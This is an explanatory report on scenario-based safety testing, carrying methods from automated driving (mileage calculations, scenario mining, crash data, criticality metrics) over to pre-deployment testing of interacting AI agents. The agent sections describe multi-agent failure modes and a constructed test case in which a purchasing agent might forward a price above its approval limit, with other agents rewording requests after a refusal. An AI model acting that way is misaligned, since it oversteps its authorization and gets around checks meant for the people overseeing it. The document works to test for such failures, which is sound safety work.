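# Scenario coverage arguments for testing interacting AI agents before deployment

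## What is a scenario coverage argument, and why do developers need one?

A scenario coverage argument is a way of reasoning about whether a system is safe to release. The developer describes the situations the system will meet in use, assembles tests that cover them, and runs the tests. If the system behaves acceptably, the developer infers that it will also do so after release. Makers of automated cars have developed this argument in the most detail. AI agents are systems built on language models that carry out tasks by calling tools and exchanging messages. Their developers face a similar problem when they want to release several agents that interact.

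A more obvious way to show that a car is safe, driving it a long way and counting the accidents, takes too long for the accidents that matter most.

### The mileage problem

The standard calculation comes from a 2016 report for the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, by Kalra and Paddock, *Driving to Safety*. Crashes on American roads killed 32,719 people in 2013, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven. Suppose a developer wants to show that its cars do no worse. If the chance of a fatal failure in any one mile is F, the chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − F)^n. The developer needs n to be so large that a car exactly as dangerous as the benchmark would get through the distance cleanly only 5% of the time:

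(1 − F)^n = 0.05, which gives n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − F) ≈ 3 / F

With F at 1.09 per 100 million miles, n is about 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

That is the favorable case, since it assumes that nobody dies. A single death raises the requirement to roughly 435 million miles. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, rather than just bound it, a developer has to observe about 96 deaths. At the benchmark rate, that would take the same fleet 8.8 billion miles and four centuries. Estimates for other places and questions are of the same order. For example, *Survey on Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Vehicles* (Riedmaier, Ponn and colleagues, 2020) cites 6.6 billion test kilometers for a motorway driving system in Germany.

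Less serious harms require fewer test miles. Americans reported 77 injuries and 190 crashes per 100 million miles, so the same formula requires about 4 million miles without an injury or 1.6 million without a crash, and a test fleet can drive that far. A bigger fleet would also shorten the test for deaths. Two thousand cars on the schedule above would cover 275 million miles in under eight months. But they would be driving on public roads before anyone had shown them to be safe, and the formula assumes that F stays the same throughout. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) points out that software updates and changing surroundings can break this assumption. If the assumption is applied strictly, a developer who changes the driving software has to start counting again.

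The developer would also learn very little from most of those miles, because nothing much happens for long stretches of a typical motorway journey. Scenario-based testing leaves out these stretches and keeps the events. It can also leave out many events that pose no challenge, such as a car moving into the lane far ahead and pulling away. Zhao and colleagues describe driving for miles as drawing situations at random, each as often as it occurs in traffic, and scenario-based testing as choosing them deliberately.

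Regulators now expect evidence of this kind. Draft UN rules would require manufacturers to support their safety claims with simulation, track tests and trials on real roads (UN News, 2026). The United Nations (2026) notified governments on 30 July 2026 that the regulation will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the contracting parties object within six months.

### Scenes, scenarios and the operating domain

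Most of the vocabulary comes from a 2015 paper by Ulbrich, Menzel and colleagues, *Defining and Substantiating the Terms Scene, Situation, and Scenario for Automated Driving*. A scene describes the road, the weather, everything that moves or could move, and how these relate to one another at one instant. A scenario describes how scenes develop over time, including what each participant does. It typically lasts around ten seconds, according to Riedmaier and colleagues. A scenario becomes a test case when the tester adds criteria for passing and failing.

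The operational design domain is the set of conditions the developer designed the system for. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles, lists conditions that include restrictions on environment, geography and time of day, and the presence or absence of certain kinds of traffic or road. A developer might restrict a system to divided motorways, in daylight, at up to 130 km/h.

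The example from here on is another car cutting in on such a motorway. Engineers describe an event like this at four levels of abstraction, from a sentence any driver would understand to something a simulator can run.

| Level | What it contains | The cut-in |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | Ordinary language | "A car in the next lane moves in front of the automated car." |
| Abstract | Formal constraints that a machine can read | A road with at least two lanes; the other car begins in a different lane and ends in the automated car's lane, ahead of it |
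| Logical | A range for every parameter | Automated car at 80 to 130 km/h; other car at 60 to 130 km/h; gap of 5 to 60 m; lane change lasting 2 to 6 seconds |
| Concrete | One value for every parameter | 110 km/h; 90 km/h; 20 m; 4 seconds |

Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer introduced the functional, logical and concrete levels in *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (2018). The abstract level was added later to connect loose language with numbers. The industry standard, ASAM's *Scenario abstraction*, now defines all four. The two upper levels specify a scenario category, which in this example is all cut-ins by another car.

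Only a concrete scenario can run as a test, and every logical scenario with continuous ranges contains infinitely many concrete ones. Even on a coarse grid, the number of runs grows quickly with the number of parameters. For a single category, testing twenty values for each of the four parameters in the table takes 160,000 runs. Adding two more parameters, such as road curvature and surface friction, raises the total to 64 million.

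A scenario called "concrete" can still leave its outcome open. The concrete cut-in fixes the starting conditions and the other car's motion, but not the automated car's behavior. If neither car changed speed, they would touch 3.6 seconds after the moment with the 20 m gap, so whether they do touch depends on the automated car. *The ConScenD Dataset* (2021), a published set of concrete driving scenarios, states that the outcome remains hypothetical until someone puts a system into the scenario. Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues (2025), in *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving*, therefore distinguish a scenario that sets starting conditions and leaves the participants' behavior to models from one that records every trajectory. Testers need the first kind, which is only as good as the models that drive the other cars.

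### The argument in six premises

Written out in full, the inference from test results to safe release needs all of the following.

1. The developer has described the operating domain correctly. If the car will meet cut-ins in heavy rain, the description includes heavy rain, both in words and in parameters. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021), a literature review, names mismatch between the verbal and the parameter version as a major source of faulty specifications.
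2. The scenario set covers that domain. It contains slow cut-ins and abrupt ones, by trucks and motorcycles as well as cars. How to count this is a subject of its own.
3. The pass criteria catch harmful outcomes. A criterion that checks only for contact with the car in front will pass an automated car that brakes so hard that the driver behind has to swerve.
4. The system passes.
5. Simulated outcomes match real ones. A car that stops in time on simulated asphalt would also have stopped on the real road, with its real brakes and with cameras that see what the simulated cameras saw.
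6. The developer knows how often each kind of scenario occurs, well enough to turn test results into a rate of failure per mile or per hour.

Running the tests shows only that the system passes them. Everything else on the list needs separate evidence, and providing it is most of the difficulty. *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving* (Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues, 2020) identifies sixteen such assumptions across the whole testing process, including complete scenario classes, validated danger measures, validated simulation and sound statistics.

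One easily overlooked assumption among the sixteen is that small changes in a scenario produce small changes in behavior. A tester who sees the car cope with the cut-in at gaps of 20 m and 25 m relies on this assumption to conclude that it will also cope at 22 m. The assumption is reasonable for brakes and tires, but it may not be for a camera system that uses machine learning to recognize objects, since a minor change in the image can lead such a system to misclassify what it sees. Covering a domain with finitely many tests depends on this assumption wherever there are untested values between two tests.

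Developers need to know exposure, meaning how often each scenario occurs, to produce a number they can compare with 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Without it, they can still say that the car handled the cut-ins in the set. Suppose that cars cut in once every 20 miles, and that the system fails in one cut-in out of a million. Cut-ins then contribute 5 failures per 100 million miles. If they really come once every 5 miles, the same test results imply 20 failures. Zhao and colleagues define the quantity of interest as the probability that the system fails in a scenario drawn at random with the frequencies of real use. When scenarios are grouped into categories, this probability is found by multiplying each category's share by the chance of failure within it and adding the results.

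In the same example, supporting "one in a million" at 95% confidence requires three million randomly drawn cut-ins without a failure, by the rule of 3 / F. Encountering that many on the road would take 60 million miles. A simulator can run them without waiting for them to occur in traffic, but the test still needs all three million. The argument then depends heavily on whether simulated outcomes match real ones.

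### AI agents, alone and in groups

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues at the Gradient Institute in Australia, 2025) describes an AI agent as a large language model combined with software that lets it act: tools it can call, a memory, and protocols for communicating. The agent observes its surroundings, chooses a next step and takes it, without following a fixed script. A multi-agent system is a group of such agents that interact. Reid and colleagues give the example of a company in which one agent processes new hires, a second opens computer accounts and a third sets up payroll.

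Reid and colleagues write that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents." This company's system could therefore be unsafe to release even if the company tests it in the natural way, one agent at a time, and every agent passes.

Testing the accounts agent alone covers only the inputs that the testers thought of, but in the group another agent produces its inputs. Suppose the testers send it a thousand well-formed requests and it grants the right access every time. After release, its requests come from the hiring agent, which shortens "contractor on a finance project" to "finance". The accounts agent does what the request called for and opens the ledgers to a contractor. The hiring agent had also passed its own test, which checked whether its summaries were readable and broadly accurate.

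Having agents check one another helps less than developers might hope, because the agents can make the same mistakes. If two reviewing agents each miss 1% of bad requests independently, both will miss about one in 10,000. If they run on the same model and misread the same wording, both may miss one in 100, and the second reviewer adds nothing. Reid and colleagues call the general problem monoculture collapse. They also describe conformity bias, in which agents reinforce one another's errors instead of evaluating them independently.

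Their case rests on mechanisms and examples, not a measured failure rate, and it concerns agents that a single organization configures and controls. This is enough to disprove the claim that safe parts make a safe whole, since that takes only one counterexample, but finding out how often real groups fail this way requires measurement. Agents that belong to different organizations with different goals should, if anything, be harder to test.

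So developers need to test the group, or at least one agent interacting with the others, and a scenario has to include what the other agents do. The method from driving seems to fit this well, but two differences prevent developers from using it unchanged.

### Two differences from driving

Driving has an agreed physical state space. Engineers may argue about which details belong in a scene, but its core is positions, speeds and accelerations, and these come with a distance: two cut-ins whose gaps differ by one meter are close together. Neurohr and colleagues (2025) build their definition of a concrete scenario on such a distance. Agents have no agreed counterpart. Suppose that, in something like a cut-in, one agent edits a shared file while the agent under test is working from it. That description is the functional level. The abstract level is also manageable, with two agents, one file,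 and an edit that falls between the tested agent's reading and its writing. The logical level is harder because the time of the edit has a range but its content does not. One could define a distance between two texts, but inserting the word "not" changes very little by most such measures and may reverse an instruction. This makes parameter ranges, grids and the assumption that neighboring tests give similar results unreliable.

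The other difference is that the agents around the system under test may adapt to it. Drivers adapt too. Riedmaier and colleagues note that road users plan their actions around what the automated car does, so a recording of how they behaved toward one car may not show how they would behave toward another. Over a longer period, human drivers may also change their habits because automated cars are on the road, as Neurohr and colleagues observed in 2020. But physics limits what a driver can do in the ten seconds of a cut-in. An agent whose payment request is refused can reword the request, split it into smaller ones, or turn to a different agent, all within the same scenario. If it has a memory, it can open the next scenario with whatever worked. Ulbrich and colleagues ended their 2015 paper by leaving open how well their definitions would work in multi-agent environments.

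This adaptation affects the scenario set, because testers cannot write down the other agents' moves before they know how the tested agent will respond. It also affects exposure. A developer may have counted how often other agents sent a certain kind of request to the old version of a system, but that count no longer applies once the new version starts to refuse the request or grants it more readily.

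## How are scenarios described and extracted from records of real behavior?

Engineers can write a cut-in scenario from experience, but they need traffic records to learn how often and how closely cars cut in. The Dutch research organization TNO collects scenarios from such records in a database called StreetWise. *Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (de Gelder, Op den Camp and colleagues, 2024) describes the StreetWise method in nine steps, from collecting data to monitoring automated cars after release. The first six turn recordings into new concrete scenarios.

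### From a recording to new cut-ins

StreetWise records traffic from a car with cameras and radar. It stores a list of nearby road users, with each one's type, position, speed and heading over time. Keeping this list instead of the images takes about a hundredth of the storage. The car's satellite position and a map add the lanes and speed limits.

Software then labels what every participant is doing at each moment. *Real-World Scenario Mining for the Assessment of Automated Vehicles* (de Gelder, Manders and colleagues, 2020) tested a version that labels another car as accelerating, braking or cruising, and as following its lane or changing to the left or right. The car is also labeled the "leader" if it is the nearest car ahead in the recording car's lane, within a set time gap. The labels depend on thresholds. For example, the software registers a lane change when the other car crosses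 the line, and places the start and end of the change roughly where the car's sideways speed drops below 0.25 m/s.

We can now find cut-ins by searching for a sequence of labels in two stages. In the first stage, another car is changing lane. In the second, which must follow directly, that car is still changing lane but has become the leader. The recording car stays in its own lane on a motorway throughout. All the labels in a stage must hold at the same instant. *Real-World Scenario Mining* and *Tagging Real-World Scenarios for the Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) both use such ordered labels, the latter for a narrower category, cut-ins where two lanes merge.

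In four hours of driving, other cars cut in 36 times. The search found 33 of these cut-ins and reported three that had not happened. Its total of 36 was therefore correct, but one in twelve of the reported cut-ins was false. Another vehicle blocked the view in one of the missed cases, and in the other two the car came out of a blind spot beside the recording car. The search may miss some of the tightest cut-ins, because a car emerging from a blind spot alongside is already close when it changes lane. With so few cases, the true detection rate could be between about 78% and 98%.

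A larger dataset illustrates the remaining steps. De Gelder, Hof and colleagues (2022), in *Scenario Parameter Generation Method and Scenario Representativeness Metric for Scenario-Based Assessment*, used 289 cut-ins from 63 hours in which 20 people drove one instrumented car along a prescribed route, an exposure of 4.6 cut-ins per hour on that route. They described each cut-in by the speed and sideways position of the car cutting in at 50 moments, plus the duration, the instrumented car's initial speed and the initial distance between the two cars.

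This makes 103 numbers, far too many for anyone to estimate from a few hundred examples how they vary together. But the numbers are closely related, since a car's speed at one moment is nearly its speed a moment later. Singular value decomposition, a standard technique in linear algebra, makes use of this. It finds a few patterns such that every cut-in is approximately the average cut-in plus some amount of each pattern:

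x ≈ μ + c₁u₁ + c₂u₂ + c₃u₃

Here x is the list of 103 numbers (rescaled so that no single quantity dominates), μ is the average list, the u's are patterns shared by all cut-ins, and each c is the amount of the corresponding pattern in this cut-in. Three patterns account for 84.5% of the variation. The approximation smooths out details, such as a brief hesitation in the middle of the lane change.

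Each cut-in is now a point in three dimensions. To estimate how likely other points are, the researchers placed a small bell curve on every observed point and averaged the curves, a technique called kernel density estimation. To sample a new cut-in, the software picks an observed one at random, shifts its three coordinates slightly, and converts them back into 103 numbers. A recorded cut-in at 90 km/h with a gap of 20 m might become one at 88 km/h with a gap of 22 m. The researchers generated 10,000 cut-ins this way from 231 of the recorded ones.

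They kept the other 58 cut-ins to check the result. Their score measures the distance between the generated cut-ins and these 58, and lower is better. To discourage copying, it adds a penalty if the generated cut-ins are closer to the 231 the method had already seen. The method scored 1.30. A conventional five-parameter description, which assumes that the other car keeps a constant speed and moves sideways in a smooth curve, scored 1.70. Describing a cut-in by two speeds, a gap and a duration simplifies it in similar ways, so it probably also loses some of the variety of real cut-ins.

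The fitted distribution can also supply the ranges of a logical scenario. UN rules for automated lane keeping require a system to avoid collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable", and de Gelder and colleagues (2024) propose a way to quantify "foreseeable". The developer chooses a threshold in events per hour and widens the ranges until cut-ins outside them are rarer than that. If the threshold is one event in 10,000 hours and there are 4.6 cut-ins per hour, the ranges can leave out at most one cut-in in 46,000. A set of 289 cut-ins contains almost no direct evidence about events that rare, so the developer has to extrapolate, for example by fitting a standard curve to the most extreme values recorded.

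This kind of extrapolation is needed because ordinary traffic contains few dangerous moments. But de Gelder and colleagues (2022) warn that the method is unlikely to generate a reckless cut-in if the recordings contain none, since every generated cut-in is a variation on a recorded one. More driving helps only slowly, because even after millions of kilometers, recording cars still meet some scenarios for the first time.

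Pooling different kinds of recordings distorts the frequencies. For instance, some recorders save data only when a car brakes hard, so simply adding their output to continuous recordings leads to an overestimate of how often drivers brake hard. Drones, which made the highD recordings of German motorways, avoid a car's blind spots but cover only the stretch of road below them. The list of scenario categories is also incomplete. StreetWise can automatically find dozens of them, but others have only a description and no detection rule.

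### Adding crashes

Developers can fill part of this gap with databases of real crashes, each of which has its own selection of cases.

| Database | What it contains | What it mostly leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| CISS (United States) | Crashes after which at least one light vehicle needed towing | Minor crashes |
| SHRP2 (United States) | Crashes and near-crashes recorded from 2010 to 2013 in more than 3,300 participants' cars | Severe crashes |
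| GIDAS Pre-Crash Matrix (Germany) | Injury crashes, reconstructed from evidence at the site and from witnesses | Crashes without injury, and details of what the drivers did |

In *Model-Based Generation of Representative Rear-End Crash Scenarios Across the Full Severity Range*, Wu, Flannagan and colleagues (2024) combined the three to represent American rear-end crashes from light contact upward. They found that reconstructions can contain the investigators' assumptions. In 15% of the cases with data on both cars, the following car was traveling at exactly 50 km/h, perhaps because investigators without better evidence assumed that the driver was traveling at the speed limit. A distribution fitted to these cases would have a spike at that speed that real traffic does not have.

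The researchers reweighted the cases so that minor and severe crashes counted in realistic proportions, measuring severity by how much the impact changed the speed of the car in front. They described each crash by twelve parameters, of which one is the initial gap and six describe the motion of the car in front. The other five concern the following car and its driver: initial speed, hardest braking, preferred time gap, how long the driver looks away from the road once the situation has become urgent, and whether the driver sets off without noticing the car ahead. The simulated driver brakes in response to how quickly the image of the car in front grows. The researchers kept only runs that ended in a crash about five seconds after the start, to match the recorded histories, and collected 5,000 such runs.

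They also weighted these crashes to match the reference data on the twelve parameters, so agreement on those parameters is partly a result of the weighting. Severity is a better check because it follows from the simulated impacts. The speed changes reach 13.8 m/s, against a maximum of 7.4 m/s in SHRP2. The overall distribution did not differ significantly from the reference, but with only 130 reference crashes, a modest difference could easily have gone undetected.

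Of 61 statistical comparisons on the parameters, two showed a significant difference, fewer than the roughly three expected by chance. But one of these differences is serious. In about one crash in six, both cars start from a standstill, and the simulated versions of these crashes include far too few short gaps between the cars. For some gap lengths, the share of crashes that began with a shorter gap is off by 50 percentage points. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the simulated driver, which does not start moving unless there is enough room ahead.

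A more basic limitation is that crash records show where human drivers failed, but contain little about how often drivers got out of the same situation unharmed and nothing about mistakes that only an automated car would make. For example, Waymo has run its driving system through reconstructed fatal crashes. These tests can show that the system avoids a human's mistake, but not that it makes no mistakes of its own.

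Software can also generate crashes in places where none happened. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) presents CrashSim, which transfers the course of a real crash to an ordinary traffic scene from nuScenes, a collection of 20-second recordings of city driving.

1. A language model that can read images examines a bird's-eye view of the scene, together with a written description and national crash statistics. It picks a nearby car that could plausibly come into conflict with the recording car.
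2. The software searches a small library of real crashes and near-crashes, drawn from SHRP2, for the closest match. It extracts six seconds of the other car's motion, as distances moved and turns made, and applies them from the chosen car's position in the new scene.
3. A generator trained on ordinary traffic produces the paths of all the surrounding cars. CrashSim steers it so that the chosen car follows the borrowed motion, reacts to the danger at about the same time as in the original, and stays on the road.

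Two earlier generators that Peng and colleagues tested produce cars that mostly keep accelerating into the collision. In CrashSim's crashes, the emergency response takes up 12% of the sequence without the library and 22% with it, still short of the 32% in real crashes. The comparison somewhat favors CrashSim, because the researchers steered the generator with much the same definitions of "risk" and "emergency response" that they used to score it. The mix of crash types is closer to reality. About 9% of the generated crashes would have to move to another of five broad categories to match the real statistics, compared with 28% without the image-reading model.

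The researchers used CrashSim to build nuCrash, a set of more than 4,000 crashes and near-crashes, and ran five driving programs on it. The programs' normalized scores differed by up to 0.08 on the original scenes and up to 0.58 on nuCrash, which makes nuCrash useful for finding out which programs perform badly and where. It cannot be used to estimate a failure rate, because it has no data on how often its scenarios occur per mile. It also contains too many lane-change crashes, because the original scenes have many cars side by side. CrashSim generated each crash based on the path the recording car took, so a program that drives differently may never get into the intended conflict.

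### Describing a scenario for AI agents

Agent systems also leave records, called traces, which contain the messages, tool calls and results from one run in order. Before extracting scenarios from traces, a developer has to decide what a scenario consists of, as driving engineers did with lanes, positions and speeds. A reasonable description would list roles, goals, permissions, shared resources, message order, timing and faults.

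In a constructed example used from here on, a company's purchasing agent negotiates with the sales agents of two suppliers, A and B, and sends approved orders to the company's payment agent. The purchasing agent may approve orders of up to $10,000, and a manager has to approve anything larger. The purchasing agent is the system under test, and the other three agents are participants.

| Part of the scenario | In the purchasing example | Does the company's trace show it? |
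|---|---|---|
| Roles | One buyer, two sellers, one payer | Yes, from senders and recipients |
| Goals | The buyer wants a low price; each seller wants a high one | Only for the company's own agents, if it stores their instructions |
| Permissions | The buyer approves up to $10,000; the payer pays any order marked as approved | No, these are in the system's settings |
| Shared resources | The order record, which the buyer writes and the payer reads | Yes, if the log includes reading as well as writing |
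| Message order | Quote, approval, revised quote, payment order | Yes |
| Timing | 40 seconds from approval to revised quote | Yes, if the clocks agree |
| Faults | A message arrives late or twice | Only if the system logs deliveries |

This company can see what the suppliers' agents write but not their instructions or internal reasoning, so it can only guess what those agents would have accepted.

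One possible scenario resembles a cut-in, in that another participant changes the situation just as the tested agent is about to act.

| Level | The late price increase |
|---|---|
| Functional | "A supplier raises its price after the buyer has approved the order, but before the buyer tells the payment agent to pay." |
| Abstract | Two sellers have open quotes; the buyer approves one; the same seller then sends a higher quote for the same goods, before the payment order |
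| Logical | Approved price of $500 to $10,000; increase of 1% to 50%; revised quote 0 to 300 seconds after approval; wording from a list of variants; message arrives once, twice or late |
| Concrete | Supplier A; $8,000; increase of 30%; 40 seconds; "Our total is now $10,400, valid today only."; message arrives once |

In the concrete scenario, the new price is above the purchasing agent's limit. If the purchasing agent forwards the new price under the old approval, the payment agent will pay a sum that only a manager could have approved. As with the cut-in, the scenario does not specify what the tested agent does. It also does not specify how supplier A's agent replies if the purchasing agent objects, so the tester must supply either more scripted messages or a working sales agent.

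Suppose the company wants to find such cases in traces from a pilot. Approvals and payment orders are easy to label because they are tool calls with fixed names. Revised quotes are harder to label because a sales agent might write "freight is now extra", which raises the price without stating a new one. A person or a language model has to interpret the message, and the company needs a test like the one on the 36 cut-ins to learn how many cases the labeling misses. The matching rule also has to change. The two stages of a cut-in follow each other directly, but dozens of unrelated messages may come between an approval and a revised quote. The rule has to allow for those messages and check that nobody gave a new approval in the meantime.

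The company could fit a distribution to the price, the increase and the delay, which are all numbers, and sample new values, as with cut-ins. It cannot do this with the wording of the messages. It could reuse recorded messages, much as developers replay old user conversations to a new model, but copies lack variety, which is why de Gelder and colleagues penalized them in 2022. A language model could write new variants, but someone would have to judge whether a supplier would send them and whether they still mean the same thing.

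### Starting from requirements and known failures

A company that has not yet run a pilot has no traces of its own, so it can start from what it wants the agents to do. In *AlphaEval*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) turned the working requirements of seven companies into 94 test tasks. They chose companies with real tasks and experts willing to help, then spent about a month with each one learning what the work involved. The companies wrote up their tasks in a standard package of instructions, input files and a scoring program. The researchers and companies then revised the tasks after trying them on AI agents, usually over three or four rounds.

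The month of discussion mattered because the first description of a task was often wrong. One company asked for agents to convert Word documents into a structured data format. The meetings revealed that the job involved working out the phases of a clinical trial, extracting the rules that trigger each visit, assigning data to form fields and checking constraints. Practitioners also left out requirements that seemed obvious to them. A developer who wrote scenarios from the original documents would leave out the same things, and counting the written requirements that the tests cover would not reveal the gaps.

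Of the 94 tasks, 23 concern procurement and operations. In a typical one, an agent receives a spreadsheet of 2,000 circuit boards with specifications and prices, and requirements in ordinary language. A program then checks whether its choice meets the constraints at a low cost. The best combination of model and software across all tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, scored 64.41 out of 100, though newer models have since replaced it and that score is out of date. The same model scored only 53.45 in OpenAI's Codex, so a scenario for agents has to specify the software around each participant's model as well as the model itself.

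AlphaEval tests one agent product at a time, on self-contained tasks that the researchers and companies extracted from longer processes. This makes scoring practical, but it can remove the handovers between agents. In the purchasing example, this approach could produce a good test of choosing between suppliers A and B but miss the price increase that arrives after approval.

A developer can find factors that concern the interaction by working backward from known ways that groups of agents fail. Reid and colleagues at the Gradient Institute list six, including the monoculture collapse and conformity bias described earlier. Each suggests a factor to vary in the purchasing example.

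| Failure mode | What goes wrong | What a tester could vary |
|---|---|---|
| Cascading reliability failure | One agent's error spreads through the others | Whether the first quote contains a wrong quantity |
| Communication failure | Agents lose or misread information, or talk in circles | Wording, and late or repeated messages |
| Monoculture collapse | Similar models make the same mistake | Whether the purchasing and payment agents use the same model |
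| Conformity bias | Agents reinforce one another's errors | Whether the payment agent sees "approved" before it checks the order |
| Deficient theory of mind | An agent misjudges what another knows or wants | Whether the payment agent has seen the revised quote |
| Mixed motives | Agents that each pursue their own goal produce a bad joint result | How strongly the sales agents' instructions reward a higher price |

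Because the list covers only agents that one organization controls, it may leave out tactics that an outside supplier's agent could use, such as waiting for an approval before raising a price. The list also doesn't include frequencies, so to estimate how often late price increases happen, the company would have to count revised quotes in its own pilot or in a comparable deployment.

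## How can danger be measured when no accident occurs?

Most cut-ins, recorded or simulated, end without contact. If a tester records only whether the cars touched, a run where the automated car stopped ten centimeters short counts the same as one where it had fifty meters to spare. A criticality metric measures how close a situation came to causing harm, whether or not harm followed. Engineers use these metrics to find dangerous moments in recordings, steer a simulator toward harder scenarios, and set pass criteria. Some also use them to estimate how many crashes to expect, which requires much stronger evidence.

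### Four metrics and one pair of cars

Suppose a car is traveling at 30 m/s (108 km/h), 25 m behind another car that is doing 20 m/s.

Time to collision (TTC) is the time until two road users touch if both carry on as predicted, usually at constant speed. When one car follows another, it is the gap d divided by the difference between the follower's speed v₁ and the leader's speed v₂:

TTC = d / (v₁ − v₂) = 25 / (30 − 20) = 2.5 s

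The 3.6 seconds in the earlier cut-in example was also a TTC. If the follower is no faster than the leader, the cars never meet and the TTC is infinite.

Required deceleration is how hard the follower must brake, on average, to avoid a collision. If the leader keeps its speed, the formula is:

a = (v₁ − v₂)² / 2d = 10² / (2 × 25) = 2 m/s²

That is moderate braking, since a car on a dry road can brake at roughly 8 m/s². But the formula assumes that braking starts immediately. If the driver takes a second to react, the gap shrinks to 15 m and the required deceleration rises to 3.3 m/s².

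Post-encroachment time (PET) suits crossing paths. It is the time between one road user leaving a shared patch of road and another entering it:

PET = t_entry (second road user) − t_exit (first road user)

Post-encroachment time (PET) is the time between one road user leaving a patch of road and another entering it. If a car turning left clears the patch at 12.0 s and an oncoming car enters it at 12.8 s, the PET is 0.8 s. Calculating PET requires no prediction, but it can only be done after the encounter is over.

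The fourth metric comes from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of formal driving rules that Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, developed at the company Mobileye. Its minimum safe distance is the gap that prevents a collision even in a specified worst case. The leader suddenly brakes at a_max. The follower accelerates at a_accel for a response time ρ, then brakes at only a_min:

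d_min = v₁ρ + ½a_accel ρ² + (v₁ + ρa_accel)² / 2a_min − v₂² / 2a_max

The first two terms are the distance the follower covers before it responds, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the leader's braking distance. (If the result is negative, the minimum is zero.) For illustration, let the response time be 0.5 s, the acceleration 2 m/s², the follower's braking 4 m/s² and the leader's 8 m/s²:

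d_min = 15 + 0.25 + 120.1 − 25 ≈ 110 m

The actual gap is 25 m, so RSS classes the situation as dangerous and requires the follower to brake at a_min or harder after the response time. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car that always does this will never hit the car ahead, provided that the leader does not reverse or brake harder than a_max. The guarantee therefore depends on the parameters. Assuming that the follower brakes at 6 m/s² instead of 4 cuts the minimum distance to 70 m. Assuming that the leader brakes harder makes the guarantee more robust but the driving more timid, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to settle the values.

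The metrics can disagree, as these four situations show (with the same RSS parameters throughout).

| Follower | Leader | Gap | TTC | Required deceleration | RSS minimum distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 8 m/s | 5 m | 2.5 s | 0.4 m/s² | 16 m |
| 30 m/s | 20 m/s | 25 m | 2.5 s | 2 m/s² | 110 m |
| 30 m/s | Stationary | 75 m | 2.5 s | 6 m/s² | 135 m |
| 30 m/s | 30 m/s | 10 m | Infinite | 0 | 79 m |

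Three of the cases have the same time to collision (TTC), but the braking they require differs by a factor of 15. In the last case, a car is tailgating at motorway speed. TTC and required deceleration both indicate no danger, but the safe distance under Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is eight times the actual gap. The measures disagree because TTC assumes that both cars keep their current speed, while RSS allows for the car in front braking hard.

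None of the four accounts for how bad a collision would be. In one model, the chance of a death is about (Δv / 31.74)⁴, where Δv is the change in a car's speed on impact in m/s. If two equally heavy cars collide without braking, Δv is half the difference in their speeds. The chance is then about 1 in 1,600 for the original pair of cars, and 1 in 20 if the car in front is stationary.

### Choosing a metric for a purpose

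Westhofen, Neurohr and colleagues (2021) review that model and many others in *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving*. They conclude that the choice of metric should depend on the application, and propose a selection procedure. The tester lists and ranks the application's requirements, determines the relevant properties of each metric, and discards metrics that don't meet the requirements, starting with the most important one. If no metric survives, the tester has to relax the requirements or find more metrics.

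They tried this with 43 metrics, aiming to search a simulator for critical versions of a left turn across the path of an oncoming car. They excluded TTC and seven related metrics because two cars on crossing paths rarely reach exactly the same point at the same time if they keep their speeds, so the TTC is infinite for most of the encounter even if the cars miss each other narrowly. They also excluded the RSS classification because it only gives a yes or no, and a search algorithm needs a graded measure of how close it is to danger. Fourteen metrics remained, including PET and required deceleration.

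Thresholds also depend on the purpose. "Time to brake" is how long a driver can wait before braking no longer prevents a collision. Westhofen and colleagues found that researchers had used a threshold of 0.4 s to decide whether emergency braking was still viable, but 1 s to classify scenarios. Searching a large set of recordings with the lower threshold could miss many critical moments. A metric designed for human drivers may also be inaccurate for an automated car, which might be able to steer clear when a human no longer could.

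The procedure requires knowing each metric's validity, or how closely it reflects the real probability and severity of an accident. For many entries, the reviewers found no evidence and relied on their own judgment.

### Do near-misses predict crashes?

The usual reason for expecting near-misses to predict accidents is the "safety pyramid", which *How good are deep learning methods for automated road safety analysis* (2025) describes as the basis for studying traffic conflicts. Ordinary encounters form its base, with near-misses above them, then minor crashes, injuries and deaths. If the layers kept fixed proportions, counting near-misses would be enough to estimate deaths. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues doubt that the relationship holds for rare, difficult cases. An automated car that fails to detect a certain kind of obstacle will not brake for it at all, so it can crash without a history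 of near-misses.

In *From Lagging to Leading*, Google researchers and academic colleagues (Li, Shahane and colleagues, 2026) compared hard braking, detected through Android Auto, with ten years of police-reported crashes on about 100,000 road segments in California and 65,000 in Virginia. After adjusting for road type, lanes, ramps and curves, they found that segments with more hard braking also had more crashes in both states. The relationship was much stronger in Virginia, with a regression coefficient of 0.23, than in California, where it was 0.02. If the model uses natural logarithms, twice as much hard braking goes with about 17% more crashes in Virginia and 1.4% more in California. So a developer can't convert braking events into crashes at one fixed rate.

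The study's braking data come from September 2025 and its crash data from earlier years, so it doesn't test whether hard braking predicts later crashes. A badly designed junction could cause both hard braking and crashes year after year. The study supports using hard braking to find dangerous roads, but it can't show that a car that brakes hard less often will crash less often.

*Simulating the Unseen* (2025) similarly concludes that near-miss metrics in general are reliable for ranking situations by severity but not for quantifying absolute risk. Many encounters with a TTC under 1.5 s end safely, and researchers disagree on what values between 1.0 and 2.5 s mean. Ranking is enough to decide which scenarios to run first, but a claim about failures per mile requires an estimate of absolute risk.

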